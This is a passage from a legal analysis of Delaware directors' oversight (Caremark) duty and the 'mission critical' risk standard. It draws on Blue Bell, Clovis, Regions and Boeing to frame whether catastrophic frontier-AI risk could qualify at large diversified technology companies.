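# Whether Catastrophic AI Risk Is "Mission Critical" at Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon

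## Directors' duty of oversight and where the phrase "mission critical" comes from

Directors of an American company must oversee the people who run it from day to day. In Delaware, whose courts have shaped much of the law on this duty, directors who make no good-faith effort to oversee the company's legal compliance and central risks breach a duty to the company and can owe it damages. A suit on this ground is called an oversight claim, or a Caremark claim, after the 1996 case that set its terms. Since 2019, Delaware judges have used the phrase "mission critical" for a risk so central to a company that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor it at board level.

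A newer question is whether catastrophic AI risk is "mission critical" at Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. This is the risk that a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, contributes to mass casualties or to at least $1 billion in damage, the scale used in SB 53, California's frontier AI statute. Frontier models are one of many businesses at each company.

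Even if a risk is mission critical, directors can handle it badly without being liable.

### Suing on the company's behalf

When poor oversight costs a company money, both the loss and the right to sue over it belong to the company. The board normally decides whether the company sues, which works poorly when the likely defendants sit on the board. The law therefore allows derivative suits, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf and any recovery goes to the company.

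A derivative suit takes a decision away from the board, so Delaware courts limit who may bring one. In *Stone v. Ritter*, Holland (2006) restated the rule for the Delaware Supreme Court. The stockholder must either ask the board to sue and show that it wrongfully refused, or show that asking would have been futile because the directors could not have decided impartially. The second option is called "demand futility", and the stockholder must support it with particular facts rather than a general complaint that the board was inattentive.

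Plaintiffs can show futility by pointing to close ties between the directors and the person the company would be suing, or by showing that the directors themselves face a "substantial likelihood of liability", since directors in that position cannot be expected to vote impartially on whether to sue themselves. Plaintiffs in oversight cases rely on the second argument because the whole board shared the duty of oversight. The seemingly procedural question of who decides whether to sue therefore becomes an early test of the lawsuit's merits.

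Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation statute lets a company adopt a charter clause that frees its directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care through carelessness, even gross carelessness. The clause cannot excuse disloyalty or conduct that is not in good faith. AmSouth, the bank whose directors were the defendants in *Stone*, had such a clause.

If a stockholder can show only carelessness, the clause protects the directors from damages. They therefore face no substantial likelihood of liability and can decide impartially whether the company should sue. Because asking them to sue would not have been futile, the court dismisses the suit before anyone has testified. To get past the clause, the stockholder must plead bad faith.

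Bad faith means knowingly disregarding one's duties, and Holland described it as different in kind from gross negligence. A few months earlier, in a case about the Walt Disney Company, the Delaware Supreme Court had given three examples: acting for some purpose other than the company's good, intending to break positive law (binding statutes, regulations and orders), and deliberately failing to act in the face of a known duty. Oversight claims mostly involve the third. Holland placed them under the duty of loyalty, reasoning that a director who is not trying to serve the company is not loyal to it, whether or not the director stands to gain.

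So the standard of liability is an obstacle in addition to the charter clause. According to H2O's *Marchand v. Barnhill (Del. 2019)*, a note in an open law casebook, the business judgment rule, under which courts defer to directors' honest decisions, covers only things that directors decided to do. When they did nothing, the deference is built into the standard of liability, because inaction breaches a duty only if it amounts to disloyalty. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for corporate disputes, was still applying that standard in August 2026, when it dismissed an oversight suit against Boeing's directors, as the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) reported.

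### Caremark and Stone v. Ritter

In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), a suit over employees' antitrust violations, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion had no duty to set up "a corporate system of espionage" to look for wrongdoing. It remained the leading case on directors' duty of oversight for three decades.

William Allen, then the chief judge of the Court of Chancery, read that holding narrowly in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), the source of the best-known standard in this field. Caremark was a health care company that had gone through a four-year federal investigation. Its stockholders argued that the directors should have known about employees' violations of a law against paying for referrals of Medicare and Medicaid patients. The parties had settled and wanted Allen's approval. In his view, the directors appeared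 to have followed procedures to keep themselves informed, and his opinion imposed no liability on anyone.

Allen added a duty for boards to satisfy themselves, in good faith, that the company has an information and reporting system good enough to bring the right matters to their attention in time. How detailed the system should be is a business judgment, and nobody can expect directors to know everything that happens inside a large company. Directors are liable only for a sustained or systematic failure, such as making no attempt to ensure that a reasonable reporting system exists. Allen called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment, and he meant it to be difficult. Markel, Morduchowitz and Catalano's *A Director's Duty of Oversight after Marchand in "Caremark" Case* explains that he thought a demanding test would help companies attract capable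 directors and encourage them to do the job in good faith.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's standard ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*, and the facts show how much can go wrong without directors being liable. AmSouth, a bank with about 600 branches in six states, paid $50 million in fines and civil penalties, mainly because employees had not filed suspicious-transaction reports required by federal law. Two men had used accounts at a Tennessee branch to run a Ponzi scheme on more than forty investors, and at least one employee had become suspicious in 2000. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, determined that the bank's anti-money-laundering program "lacked adequate board and management oversight".

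The suit failed anyway. The plaintiffs conceded that no warnings had reached the directors, and the board had put money, staff and procedures into a compliance program. A regulator had found the board's oversight inadequate, but inadequate oversight does not by itself establish bad faith.

*Stone* also sorted oversight claims into two kinds, in a passage that the H2O casebook quotes:

- A reporting-system claim is that the directors utterly failed to put in place any system for bringing a risk to their attention.
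- A red-flag claim is that the directors had a system and consciously failed to monitor it. In the usual version, clear warnings reached the board and it knowingly ignored them.

For either kind of claim, the plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. In a red-flag claim, the evidence could be a memo, a presentation or a letter from a regulator. In a reporting-system claim, the complaint is that nothing reached the board, so the most natural evidence of knowledge is the importance of the risk. If a subject is so plainly central that no director could have overlooked it, and the board still made no effort to hear about it, a judge can infer that the neglect was conscious. The court in the Blue Bell case relied on this kind of inference.

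### Blue Bell

Blue Bell Creameries, of Brenham, Texas, was the third-largest ice cream maker in the United States, according to *How ice cream maker Blue Bell blew it* (Elkind, 2015). It had three plants, in Texas, Oklahoma and Alabama, and the Kruse family had led it for most of a century. In 2015 its products carried the bacterium listeria, and federal health officials linked them to ten infections and three deaths.

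Jack Marchand, a stockholder, brought a derivative suit against the directors and two executives. The Court of Chancery dismissed it, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it in June 2019. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) based his account of the years before the outbreak on Marchand's complaint and the board's minutes, drawing every fair inference in Marchand's favor, as the law requires on a motion to dismiss.

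Starting in 2009, federal and state inspectors repeatedly found problems at the plants, including condensation dripping into ice cream cartons, standing water, open tanks, and a spider and its web near the ingredients. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. Managers knew about these problems, but the minutes of the board's 2014 meetings do not mention listeria. Sanitation came up once, in September, when an executive told the directors that an outside audit "went well".

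On February 13, 2015, Texas health officials notified Blue Bell of positive samples. The board met six days later but did not discuss them. Its first recorded discussion of the problem was on February 25, two days after the company began a limited recall, and the directors left the response to management. In March, as the recall widened, they passed a resolution supporting the chief executive, Paul Kruse, and his staff. On April 20, Blue Bell recalled all its products.

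The company shut all its plants, laid off more than a third of its workforce and ran short of cash. A fund controlled by the investor Sid Bass provided $125 million of credit and bought a $100 million warrant to acquire 42% of the company. The fund also received a board seat with a third of the votes. In an oversight suit, lawyers call this kind of loss "corporate trauma." As Strine said, the three deaths were the far greater harm, but the derivative suit concerned the damage to the company.

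To show futility in his claim against the executives, Marchand needed to cast doubt on the independence of directors holding eight of the board's 15 votes. The trial judge thought he had done so for seven. The Supreme Court added the vote of W.J. Rankin, a retired finance chief who had started as the assistant to Kruse's father. The Kruse family had led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a college building after Rankin. Plaintiffs may now find it harder to make such a showing, because SB 21, a recent change to Delaware's corporation statute, strengthened the presumption that directors are independent. The law firm Sidley reports that the Court of Chancery ruled against the stockholder when it first interpreted the change, in *Ayers v. Foley*.

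On the claim against the board, the trial judge had pointed out that Blue Bell did have controls, including a sanitation manual, written procedures for complaints, an outside laboratory, government inspections and regular reports from management to the board on operations. The judge thought Marchand was really complaining that these controls had worked badly, which is not enough for an oversight claim.

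The Supreme Court agreed with that last proposition and disagreed about the facts. The controls belonged to management. At board level, on Marchand's account:

- no committee dealt with food safety;
- no rule or routine required managers to report on it to the directors;
- no meeting in the year was set aside for it;
- the directors heard some good news about safety and none of the bad.

Complying with food regulations did not satisfy the board's duty of oversight, because those rules mostly govern what happens in the plant. Nor did general talk about operations. Strine wrote that the duty would be "a chimera" if such talk were enough, since management says something about operations at nearly every board meeting of nearly every company.

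Food safety needed attention from the board itself because Blue Bell was "a monoline company that makes a single product" and could thrive only if customers trusted that product to be safe. Later in the opinion, the court wrote the sentence that lawyers have quoted ever since: "In Blue Bell's case, food safety was essential and mission critical."

That is the only time the phrase appears in the opinion. Strine did not define it. Elsewhere he wrote of a company's "central compliance risks", of an issue "intrinsically critical to the company's business operation", and of the "most central consumer safety and legal compliance issue" that Blue Bell faced. These are not quite the same thing. A risk can be critical to a business without being a matter of legal compliance, and a compliance duty can be serious without the business depending on it. At Blue Bell nobody needed to choose, since food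 safety was a legal requirement, a danger to customers' lives and the condition of every sale the company made. Later courts have had to work out which of these features matter. (Even "single product" was a slight simplification. In a footnote Strine conceded that the company also made frozen yogurt.)

Lawyers disagree about how much *Marchand* changed. The H2O casebook says Delaware courts had long dismissed every oversight claim until *Marchand*. Markel and colleagues think the decision is consistent with *Caremark* and did not make claims easier to bring. They seem right about the wording of the test, which still only requires a board to try. But the Delaware Supreme Court looked for that effort at board level and on the subject that mattered most to the company, so a board with plenty of general controls could now fail the test.

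### Surviving dismissal and losing at trial

In 2019 Marchand won the right to discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The justices decided that his allegations, if true, supported an inference of bad faith. They did not decide whether the allegations were true or whether the directors had innocent explanations.

Even getting that far takes evidence that outsiders rarely have. Marchand had used a Delaware statute that lets stockholders inspect a company's books and records, and his best argument became the lack of regular discussion of food safety in Blue Bell's board minutes. Markel and colleagues advise directors to record their discussions of risk. Delaware's legislature has since narrowed investors' access to internal documents in direct response to the growing number of oversight claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell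 Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026).

For years no oversight claim reached judgment after a full trial. Courts dismissed most of them, and defendants tended to settle the rest. The drug distributor Cencora settled a suit over opioid shipments for $111 million. Bloomberg Law's *This Week in Chancery Court* recounts that a trial of claims against Meta's leaders over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal ended in a settlement on its second day, in July 2025. The amount was $190 million. These sums are poor evidence of where liability begins, because a settlement of that size shows that the defendants had something to fear from a trial but does not establish what a judge would have found.

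Blue Bell's case did go to trial. Before that, a special committee of the company's board investigated the outbreak and took the unusual step of pursuing the claims itself, which put the company on the plaintiff's side. In 2024 the committee handed the case back to the estate of Marchand, who had died in 2022. Blue Bell then argued that a $60 million settlement of a related suit in 2020 had released the claims, but Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook rejected the argument in December 2025.

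Cook began hearing the case on February 24, 2026. Kruse, the former chief executive, who had earlier pleaded guilty to a federal misdemeanor over the outbreak, testified that the company's leaders regularly reviewed food safety inspection reports and that the board met monthly and kept detailed minutes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026). But two days later Andy Kollman, the vice president of operations, testified that Blue Bell had found possible listeria in its products in 2011, and that the chief executive at the time had stopped further testing and sent the products out for sale. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026) reported his testimony.

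If Kollman is right, the evidence against Kruse is serious. It is weaker against the outside directors, because a chief executive who suppresses tests may also hide the results from the board. Cook pressed the witnesses on what senior leaders had known about the danger and when, and he appeared especially interested in sanitation complaints from the US Army, a large customer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Executive Grilled on US Army’s Sanitation Concerns* (2026).

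The trial ended in the last week of March. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) said the directors would very likely win because bad faith is so hard to prove, but noted that several days of their testimony had raised the court's eyebrows. As of early December 2026, Cook has not ruled.

Frank Favia, a partner at Mayer Brown, told Bloomberg Law that a ruling from Cook might show what evidence proves bad faith, how closely a failure of oversight must connect to the company's loss, and how far "mission critical compliance" extends. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, said the court could explain how companies must comply but still set the standard so high that it "has no real bite". Until Cook rules, nearly everything known about mission critical risk comes from decisions on whether a case may go forward.

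Whatever he decides, the facts will still be those of a company with one product. Blue Bell sold only ice cream, so a threat to the safety of its ice cream was plainly a threat to the company. That link needs to be argued for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, because each has several substantial businesses, any one of which could fail without ending the others. A catastrophe involving a frontier model might kill far more people than the 2015 listeria outbreak did and still leave the company that built the model with most of its revenue. *Marchand* does not settle whether a risk like that can be mission critical, because the court did not need to decide that question in a case about an ice cream maker.

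## How courts decide that a risk is mission critical, and what the label changes

Delaware's courts have given no formula for deciding whether a risk is mission critical. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from a research team at Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, finds no clear standard in the decisions. *Conceptualizing Caremark*, a 2025 law article, calls the duty of oversight one of the most important doctrines in corporate law and one of the least articulated.

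One reason is that a plaintiff does not have to prove that a risk was mission critical. *Splitting Caremark's Atom* (Bubb and Cohen, 2026) treats a risk's centrality as evidence of bad faith, not as a separate element of the claim. So the facts judges collect mostly bear on whether the directors in the case could have failed to notice that the subject needed their attention.

The terminology is also loose, since Strine wrote of "central compliance risks" as well as "mission critical" ones. Vice Chancellor Laster addressed the difference in a March 2023 opinion dismissing claims against the directors of McDonald's. He thought it fair to infer that every mission critical risk is a central compliance risk, but said some central compliance risks might not be mission critical.

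### Clovis Oncology

The second single-product case came on October 1, 2019, less than four months after *Marchand*. It involved Clovis Oncology, a biopharmaceutical company whose business depended on one experimental cancer drug. According to McLaughlin and McGovern (2020), in *Director Oversight Duty Claims*, the stockholders alleged that the drug's clinical trial had a standard protocol for measuring whether it worked, and that the directors knew neither investors nor the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would accept unconfirmed results. Reports to the board, including management's own presentations, allegedly indicated that the company was counting unconfirmed responses anyway. The stockholders claimed that the directors did nothing and let Clovis mislead the market about the drug.

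The Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the suit. Unlike Blue Bell's directors, Clovis's directors had received many warnings, and the claim was that they had ignored these red flags. The court still used the phrase "mission critical" in its decision.

### What judges look at

The most obvious sign that a risk is mission critical is how much of the business depends on the product. The Clovis court called the drug "intrinsically critical to the company's business operation", and every director must have known that. The inference is weaker for a company with several businesses. A judge would then need a way to measure how much the company depends on each one, and revenue, profit, capital spending and expected growth can rank them differently. Courts have not set a measure or a threshold, but they have said that a complex company can still have mission critical risks. In 2020 the Court of Chancery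 applied the label at AmerisourceBergen, a drug distributor it called "relatively more complex" than Blue Bell or Clovis.

A principal regulator helps a plaintiff in two ways. An agency that inspects plants or approves drugs keeps reminding the company what matters, so directors cannot easily say they overlooked it. The agency also enforces positive law, and an oversight claim rarely succeeds without a violation of law. Bubb and Cohen give the example of Silicon Valley Bank, whose board was inattentive before the bank collapsed. The board neglected ordinary business risk, and directors are generally free to choose among lawful risks but not to break the law.

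For much the same reason, a large financial exposure is not enough. According to Sidley's *Caremark Claims Limited* (2026), the Court of Chancery held in *Marchner v. B. Riley Financial* that the duty of oversight concerns a company's internal compliance systems, and that stockholders cannot use it to second-guess a failed investment.

A company with many businesses usually has many regulators, so being heavily regulated overall does not single out any one risk as central. The lack of a principal regulator for a product may also matter less than it seems. Regions Financial, an Alabama bank, paid $191 million in 2022 over overdraft fees that a federal regulator found illegal. No agency had issued formal regulations on the practice, though there were general statutes against unfair and deceptive conduct and some published guidance. In *Brewer v. Turner*, the chief judge of the Court of Chancery,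 McCormick (2025), still found it "reasonably conceivable that overdraft practices were a central compliance risk". She reasoned that Regions offers retail banking services, although the bank also had commercial, mortgage, investment banking and wealth management businesses.

Directors have a harder time giving an innocent explanation for neglecting a risk that endangers life. Listeria kills people, so no director acting in good faith could treat it as a minor matter. It is less clear how much weight judges give to the danger itself, because a derivative suit is about the company's losses. Robert Bishop and Frank Partnoy argue in an unpublished 2026 manuscript that these suits should gain significance as the threat to human life grows. McCormick (2026), in *Los Angeles City Employees’ Retirement System v. Sanford*, mentions their proposal in a footnote without adopting it. Danger to life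 cannot be a requirement, since overdraft fees can be mission critical without endangering anyone's life.

A danger to life may not be enough to make a risk mission critical at a company with many businesses, because a fatal failure in one of them can cost the company little relative to its size. A risk of mass casualties might threaten even a very large company, through lawsuits and the loss of permission to operate, but a plaintiff would have to show how.

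Another factor is whether a failure could stop the company from operating. Blue Bell shut every plant, and Clovis could not expect the FDA to accept its results. The Safra Center's team emphasizes this factor, describing mission critical failures as ones that "impair the company's ability to do business". If that is read strictly, almost no risk at a diversified company would be mission critical, because a failure that closes one division leaves the others open. The Regions decision is some evidence against the strict reading, because the bank stayed in business and the $191 million was about 0.1% of its more than $160 billion in assets. But McCormick was ruling on a motion to dismiss and only had to find the point conceivable.

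A company's own words are the most direct evidence that a risk is mission critical, because they show what directors thought was important without the court having to infer it from the nature of the business. The Clovis court noted that the board was "laser-focused" on the drug. But large companies call many things essential, so general statements prove little. In a suit over unpaid pensions at the insurer MetLife, the plaintiffs relied on codes of conduct and committee charters. The court answered that a problem can fall within a committee's responsibilities without its members having known of the problem and disregarded it.

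A statement that a subject is vital shows that the directors knew it mattered, which helps a plaintiff who claims that the board had no system for monitoring it. But it does not show that the directors knew something was going wrong, which a plaintiff must show for a red-flag claim. A company that calls a risk vital has also often assigned it to a committee, which makes it hard to allege that there was no system at all.

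### Narrow and broad readings

King (2021), in *Marchand v. Barnhill's Impact on the Duty of Oversight*, reduces the test to two factors, product concentration and heavy regulation. When both are present, she argues, a court can identify an essential compliance concern and infer that directors who neglected it did so consciously. A company can sell several products and still meet the first factor if one is particularly significant to its success. The second factor is narrower than its name suggests, because she looks for one primary outside regulator. She applied the factors to the complaint against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX crashes and predicted that it would survive a motion to dismiss, which it did later that year.

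Pickle (2021), in *Not Everyone Is Screaming for Ice Cream*, gives more weight to regulation and reads *Marchand* as setting a much stricter standard for highly regulated industries such as food and drugs. On King's reading, a diversified company can qualify if it has one dominant product under one main regulator, but probably not if it has five businesses of similar size and a dozen regulators.

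The Safra Center's team reads the cases more generously and sorts them into three types:

- legal risks at the core of a company with a single line of business;
- legal risks in a key operation of a company with several, where a violation runs directly against the central purpose of the business;
- risks outside positive law, where the company relies heavily on the thing at risk, the risk is everywhere, and non-binding rules point to a duty to act.

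The second type would matter a great deal to a diversified company, but the support for it is weaker than it appears. The team cites two cases for it, AmerisourceBergen and Clovis, and the court described Clovis as a single-product company. The third type is based on one cybersecurity suit.

Laster's reading is broader still. He wrote that "mission critical" had acquired "talismanic importance". In his view, *Marchand* requires a board at least to try to monitor the company's central compliance risks, and the duty may require more. The law firm Goodwin (2023) told clients that oversight duties extend beyond mission critical risks, and Mayer Brown read the opinion the same way.

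King and Laster disagree less than this suggests. King describes when a judge can most easily infer bad faith, while Laster describes how far the duty extends, and the duty has little force for peripheral risks. Bubb and Cohen point out that the McDonald's litigation also produced the statement that directors may decide in good faith what resources, "if any", to spend on monitoring a peripheral risk. A board can therefore have a duty to oversee such a risk and still be very hard to sue for neglecting it.

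### What the label changes

The label changes what kind of oversight the board has to point to when defending against a reporting-system claim. Almost every large company has an audit committee, a compliance office and a hotline, and these are usually enough to defeat the claim. In a 2019 suit over J.C. Penney's price advertising, the plaintiff conceded in the complaint that the audit committee oversaw legal compliance, and so could not allege an utter failure of oversight.

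If the risk is mission critical, a judge looks for a board-level system that covers it. In September 2025, in a suit over quality control at the bankrupt company Teligent, McCormick read *Marchand* to mean that a reasonably designed system must at a minimum address mission critical risks, the National Law Review reports. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Allows Another Caremark Claim to Proceed* quotes her finding that Teligent's case was "about as close to an utter failure" as it gets. So a gap in oversight that might otherwise look like a choice about priorities becomes evidence that directors knowingly neglected their duty.

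Bubb and Cohen note that even when a risk is mission critical, judges do not assess how good the board's monitoring system is. A board that gets mediocre quarterly reports on such a risk is therefore far safer from liability than one that gets none.

In a red-flag claim, the directors already knew of a warning, and the dispute is over why they did not act on it. The Clovis court wrote that when outside regulations govern a company's mission critical operations, the board's oversight "must be more rigorously exercised", and that each director should be a "careful observer" who watches those regulatory issues closely. Directors often respond that they did not understand the warning or thought it could wait. Those excuses are less believable when the warning concerns the one drug the company depends on.

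The same excuses succeeded in the MetLife case, where the risk was not labeled mission critical. The insurer had lost touch with some people who were owed pensions, and it took a $510 million charge. A year before it disclosed the problem, its chief auditor had given the audit committee a report noting weak controls in this area, among others. The court still dismissed the suit, holding that failing to fix a reported defect at once is not bad faith unless the need to act is so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. The size of the loss does not explain why the claim against Regions' directors survived and this one did not, since MetLife's charge was more than twice what Regions paid.

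Directors who make a serious effort to address a risk have a good defense even when the risk is clearly mission critical. In August 2026, the Court of Chancery declined to treat Boeing's extensive board reports on safety as evidence of disloyalty, according to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026).

### Claims that survive without the label

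The clearest example is *Hughes v. Hu* (April 2020), which concerned a company that had to restate three years of its accounts. McLaughlin and McGovern stress that this was not a single-product company under mission critical regulations. It had an audit committee, a finance chief, an internal audit department, a code of ethics and an independent auditor. But the audit committee typically met once a year and never for more than an hour, although the company had publicly disclosed serious weaknesses in its financial reporting and promised to fix them. The committee also left the replacement of the outside auditor to management and approved related-party transactions by written consent. The court said the company had only "the trappings of oversight" and inferred that the directors had consciously turned a blind eye.

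A skeptic could say that the court in *Hughes* relied on the idea of "mission critical" risk without using the words, because accurate accounts are central to any public company. That may be right, and it would mean that a risk can be central to a company because of a duty that every public company has, whatever it sells.

In *Brewer v. Turner*, the Regions case, McCormick found it conceivable that the risk was central, but the claim survived because of how the directors responded to a warning. Regions approved card purchases when customers had enough money, posted them later in batches, and charged an overdraft fee if other payments had drained the account by then. In November 2019 the board received a draft complaint from Jeffrey Lee, a former deputy general counsel, who said the bank had fired him for objecting to the practice. He alleged that executives were delaying a change until they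 had a plan to raise more overdraft revenue. The bank settled with Lee within the month, and a law firm it hired to review the practice reported to the audit committee in December. The fees continued until July 2021. McCormick found it reasonably conceivable that the directors had knowingly let the illegal practice continue while the bank looked for replacement income. The plaintiff therefore hardly needed to argue that the risk was central, because a board that knowingly lets a company break the law for profit is disloyal whatever the size of the business line.

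The *Sanford* decision of January 2026 concerned eXp World Holdings, a real estate company. The complaint alleged that two leading agents had drugged and raped other agents at company events for years, and that directors received repeated reports. The directors conceded that they had received a warning in April 2022, after which the company opened an investigation. Against outside counsel's advice, the company put two people in charge who had helped reject an earlier request from one of the women. McCormick thought the board's efforts were weak enough to support an inference of bad faith.

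*Sanford* does not decide whether sexual misconduct must be "mission critical" to support a claim. The directors did not dispute that the misconduct was a central compliance risk, or even that it was mission critical for a real estate company, so McCormick did not need to rule on the question. Her wording is slightly at odds with Laster's. He wrote that a red-flag claim need not concern a mission critical risk, while she described a red flag as something that informs directors of a central compliance risk, which suggests that a peripheral one might not be enough. *Sanford* does add an example of a risk that could not have been identified using King's factors, because how people at a company treat each other has little to do with product concentration or a principal regulator.

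### Has the doctrine grown too large?

Vice Chancellor Will had warned against "doctrinal sprawl" a few weeks earlier, in December 2025. In *Brola v. Lundgren* she dismissed a suit to recover about $1.6 million that a company owed because a director had sexually harassed employees. She reasoned that employment law already provided a remedy and that the duty of loyalty should not become "a general morality code". The suit concerned a director's own misconduct, not oversight, but the defendants in *Sanford* relied on the decision.

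McCormick declined to follow it. Federal agencies regulate aircraft and ice cream too, she wrote, and that had not stopped the suits against Boeing's and Blue Bell's directors. She added that the obstacles to derivative suits limit sprawl, and that lawyers who are paid out of the recovery have no reason to sue over small harms. Bubb and Cohen accept that this may keep the number of suits down but say it does not explain why the duty should reach the conduct at all. *Brola* was on appeal to the Delaware Supreme Court when they wrote in August 2026.

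Yehonatan Shiman also calls the doctrine oversized, but he is referring to its reputation. His *Oversizing Caremark* (2025) examined all the Delaware oversight decisions since 1996 and concluded that the supposed revolution is "more rhetoric than reality" because courts rarely hold directors liable, even though boards have changed their practices. His September 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog opens with the Meta trial, perhaps the first trial of an oversight claim involving a public company's director. The stockholders sought $8 billion and settled for about 2% of that.

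More claims now get past dismissal, and McCormick alone let the suits over Teligent, Regions and eXp go forward between September 2025 and January 2026. This is a weak counterargument, because none of the three decisions established liability, and a law firm memo on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance describes the August 2026 Boeing ruling as a turn back toward a narrower view.

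If directors use the phrase "mission critical" to help decide what to monitor, it matters even if no court ever orders a director to pay. Shiman finds that boards do behave differently, and Bubb and Cohen note that Allen expected his *Caremark* opinion to work mainly by making clear to directors what their job was.

Bubb and Cohen doubt that the mission critical label steers directors well. It puts the most legal pressure on risks that threaten the whole company, which the company already has the strongest reasons to watch. Boards can even have an incentive not to monitor peripheral risks, because a reporting system may produce warnings that they cannot then ignore, whereas without one a plaintiff usually has no facts to plead. An ice cream maker cannot treat the safety of its ice cream as peripheral, but a company with many businesses has more room to treat a dangerous activity that way.

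## Boeing: two oversight suits at a company with one dominant business

Boeing sells fighter jets, satellites, weapons, spare parts and maintenance as well as airliners. Stockholders have twice sued its directors over the safety of the airliners, first after two crashes that killed 346 people and then after a panel blew out of a plane in flight. Judge Morgan Zurn ruled on both suits. She let the first proceed against the directors in September 2021, when she was a vice chancellor of the Court of Chancery, and dismissed the second in August 2026, soon after her appointment to the Delaware Supreme Court.

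### How much of Boeing depended on airliners

Boeing (2019) reported revenue of $101.1 billion and an operating profit of $12.0 billion for 2018, the year of the first crash. Three businesses brought in nearly all of the revenue.

| Business | Revenue | Share of revenue | Operating profit | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial Airplanes | $60.7 billion | 60% | $7.9 billion | 65% |
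| Defense, Space & Security | $23.2 billion | 23% | $1.6 billion | 13% |
| Global Services | $17.0 billion | 17% | $2.5 billion | 21% |

The last column gives each business's share of combined earnings, before pension adjustments and company-wide costs that Boeing does not assign to any business. A financing arm earned the remaining 1%.

The share of Boeing's business that came from airliners depends on the measure. Airliners made up $412 billion of its $490 billion order backlog, or 84%. Their share of 2018 revenue falls to 57% under an accounting change Boeing made in 2019, which counts military versions of its airliners as defense products. Boeing's services business also sells to airlines, so the company depended on commercial aviation more than either revenue figure suggests.

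Airliners would come first by a wide margin whichever measure a judge picked. The choice matters more for the smaller businesses. In 2018, defense had about $6 billion more revenue than services but $0.9 billion less profit, so Boeing depended more on defense by revenue and more on services by profit.

Boeing's 2019 results show how much the company depended on its airliner business. The 737 MAX accounted for 256 of the 806 airliners Boeing delivered in 2018, and regulators around the world grounded it in March 2019. Boeing (2020) reported that revenue fell 24% that year and that the defense business earned $2.6 billion, but the airliner business lost so much that the company made an operating loss of about $2.0 billion.

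Unlike Blue Bell, Boeing kept operating through its crisis. If "mission critical" covered only failures that could shut a company down, even the 737 MAX crisis might not qualify.

### The 737 MAX crashes and the 2021 decision

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from a competing Airbus model. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software, called MCAS, that automatically pushed the nose down. The software could act on a faulty reading from a single sensor, and Boeing had not properly explained it to pilots or to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that certifies aircraft.

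On October 29, 2018, a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed and killed all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed and killed 157. In both cases the software had forced the plane down.

Zurn (2021) concluded in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* that, if the stockholders' account was true, most of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability on both a reporting-system claim and a red-flag claim.

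She compared Boeing's board with Blue Bell's to assess the reporting-system claim. No committee of Boeing's board had direct responsibility for airplane safety. The audit committee dealt with risk in general, but mostly with financial risk. Safety was not a regular item on the board's agenda, and no procedure required managers to report on it. Managers chose what to tell the directors, mainly favorable news or information about production and strategy. Employees had complained to managers about the safety of the 737 MAX, but according to the stockholders, those complaints never reached the board.

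The directors answered that management had reported to them regularly and that the FAA closely supervised the company. Zurn thought neither point was enough to defeat the claim. The Delaware Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments in the Blue Bell case.

The judge still needed a basis for inferring that the directors knew they were falling short. One was public remarks by David Calhoun, then the lead independent director and later Boeing's chief executive. After the crashes, he told journalists that the board had taken prompt and careful steps, which the stockholders alleged it had not taken. If the stockholders were right, his remarks showed that he knew what the board should have done. The inference of bad faith was therefore based on more than the importance of airplane safety, and a plaintiff at another company may not have similar remarks to cite.

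The directors disputed this account. In the *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, they stressed that the court had ruled on a partial record and said they were confident in what the full record, including complete transcripts of Calhoun's remarks, would show.

The red-flag claim was about the months between the crashes. The directors knew that a new model had crashed, killing everyone on board, and the press soon reported that Boeing had withheld information about the software. The board first convened more than three weeks after the crash, on an optional telephone call. On the stockholders' account, it treated the crash as a public relations and litigation problem. In February 2019 it decided to put off its own investigation, and the second plane crashed the following month. Zurn found it reasonable to infer that the directors had seen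 a warning about the plane's safety and knowingly failed to act on it.

Only the reporting-system claim could make directors liable for the Lion Air crash as well as the second one, because the other claim is that they ignored the warning from the Lion Air crash.

She spent little time on whether airplane safety was mission critical. She reasoned that it was as essential to Boeing as food safety was to Blue Bell, and that outside regulators governed it. She did not weigh airliners against defense or services, or say what share of revenue or profit a business needs before its risks can be mission critical. The ruling is good authority that a company with more than one product can have a mission critical risk. It gives no method for deciding whether a risk is mission critical when it arises in a business that is less obviously the company's main one.

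*Max Oversight Duties* (Shapira, 2022) called the decision "a pivotal moment in corporate law". *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas, 2021) placed it in a series of cases in which a product safety disaster had exposed independent directors to possible personal liability. However, the court was ruling only on allegations, and it dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers.

### What Boeing agreed to change

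The parties settled in November 2021, two months after the ruling, so no court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith. The court approved the settlement the following March. Boeing received $237.5 million, about 2% of its 2018 operating profit.

The settlement also changed how the board oversaw safety. As Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, later described the terms, they called for:

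- an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors;
- an internal safety organization answering to the chief engineer and to that committee;
- regular safety reports to the committee and the full board;
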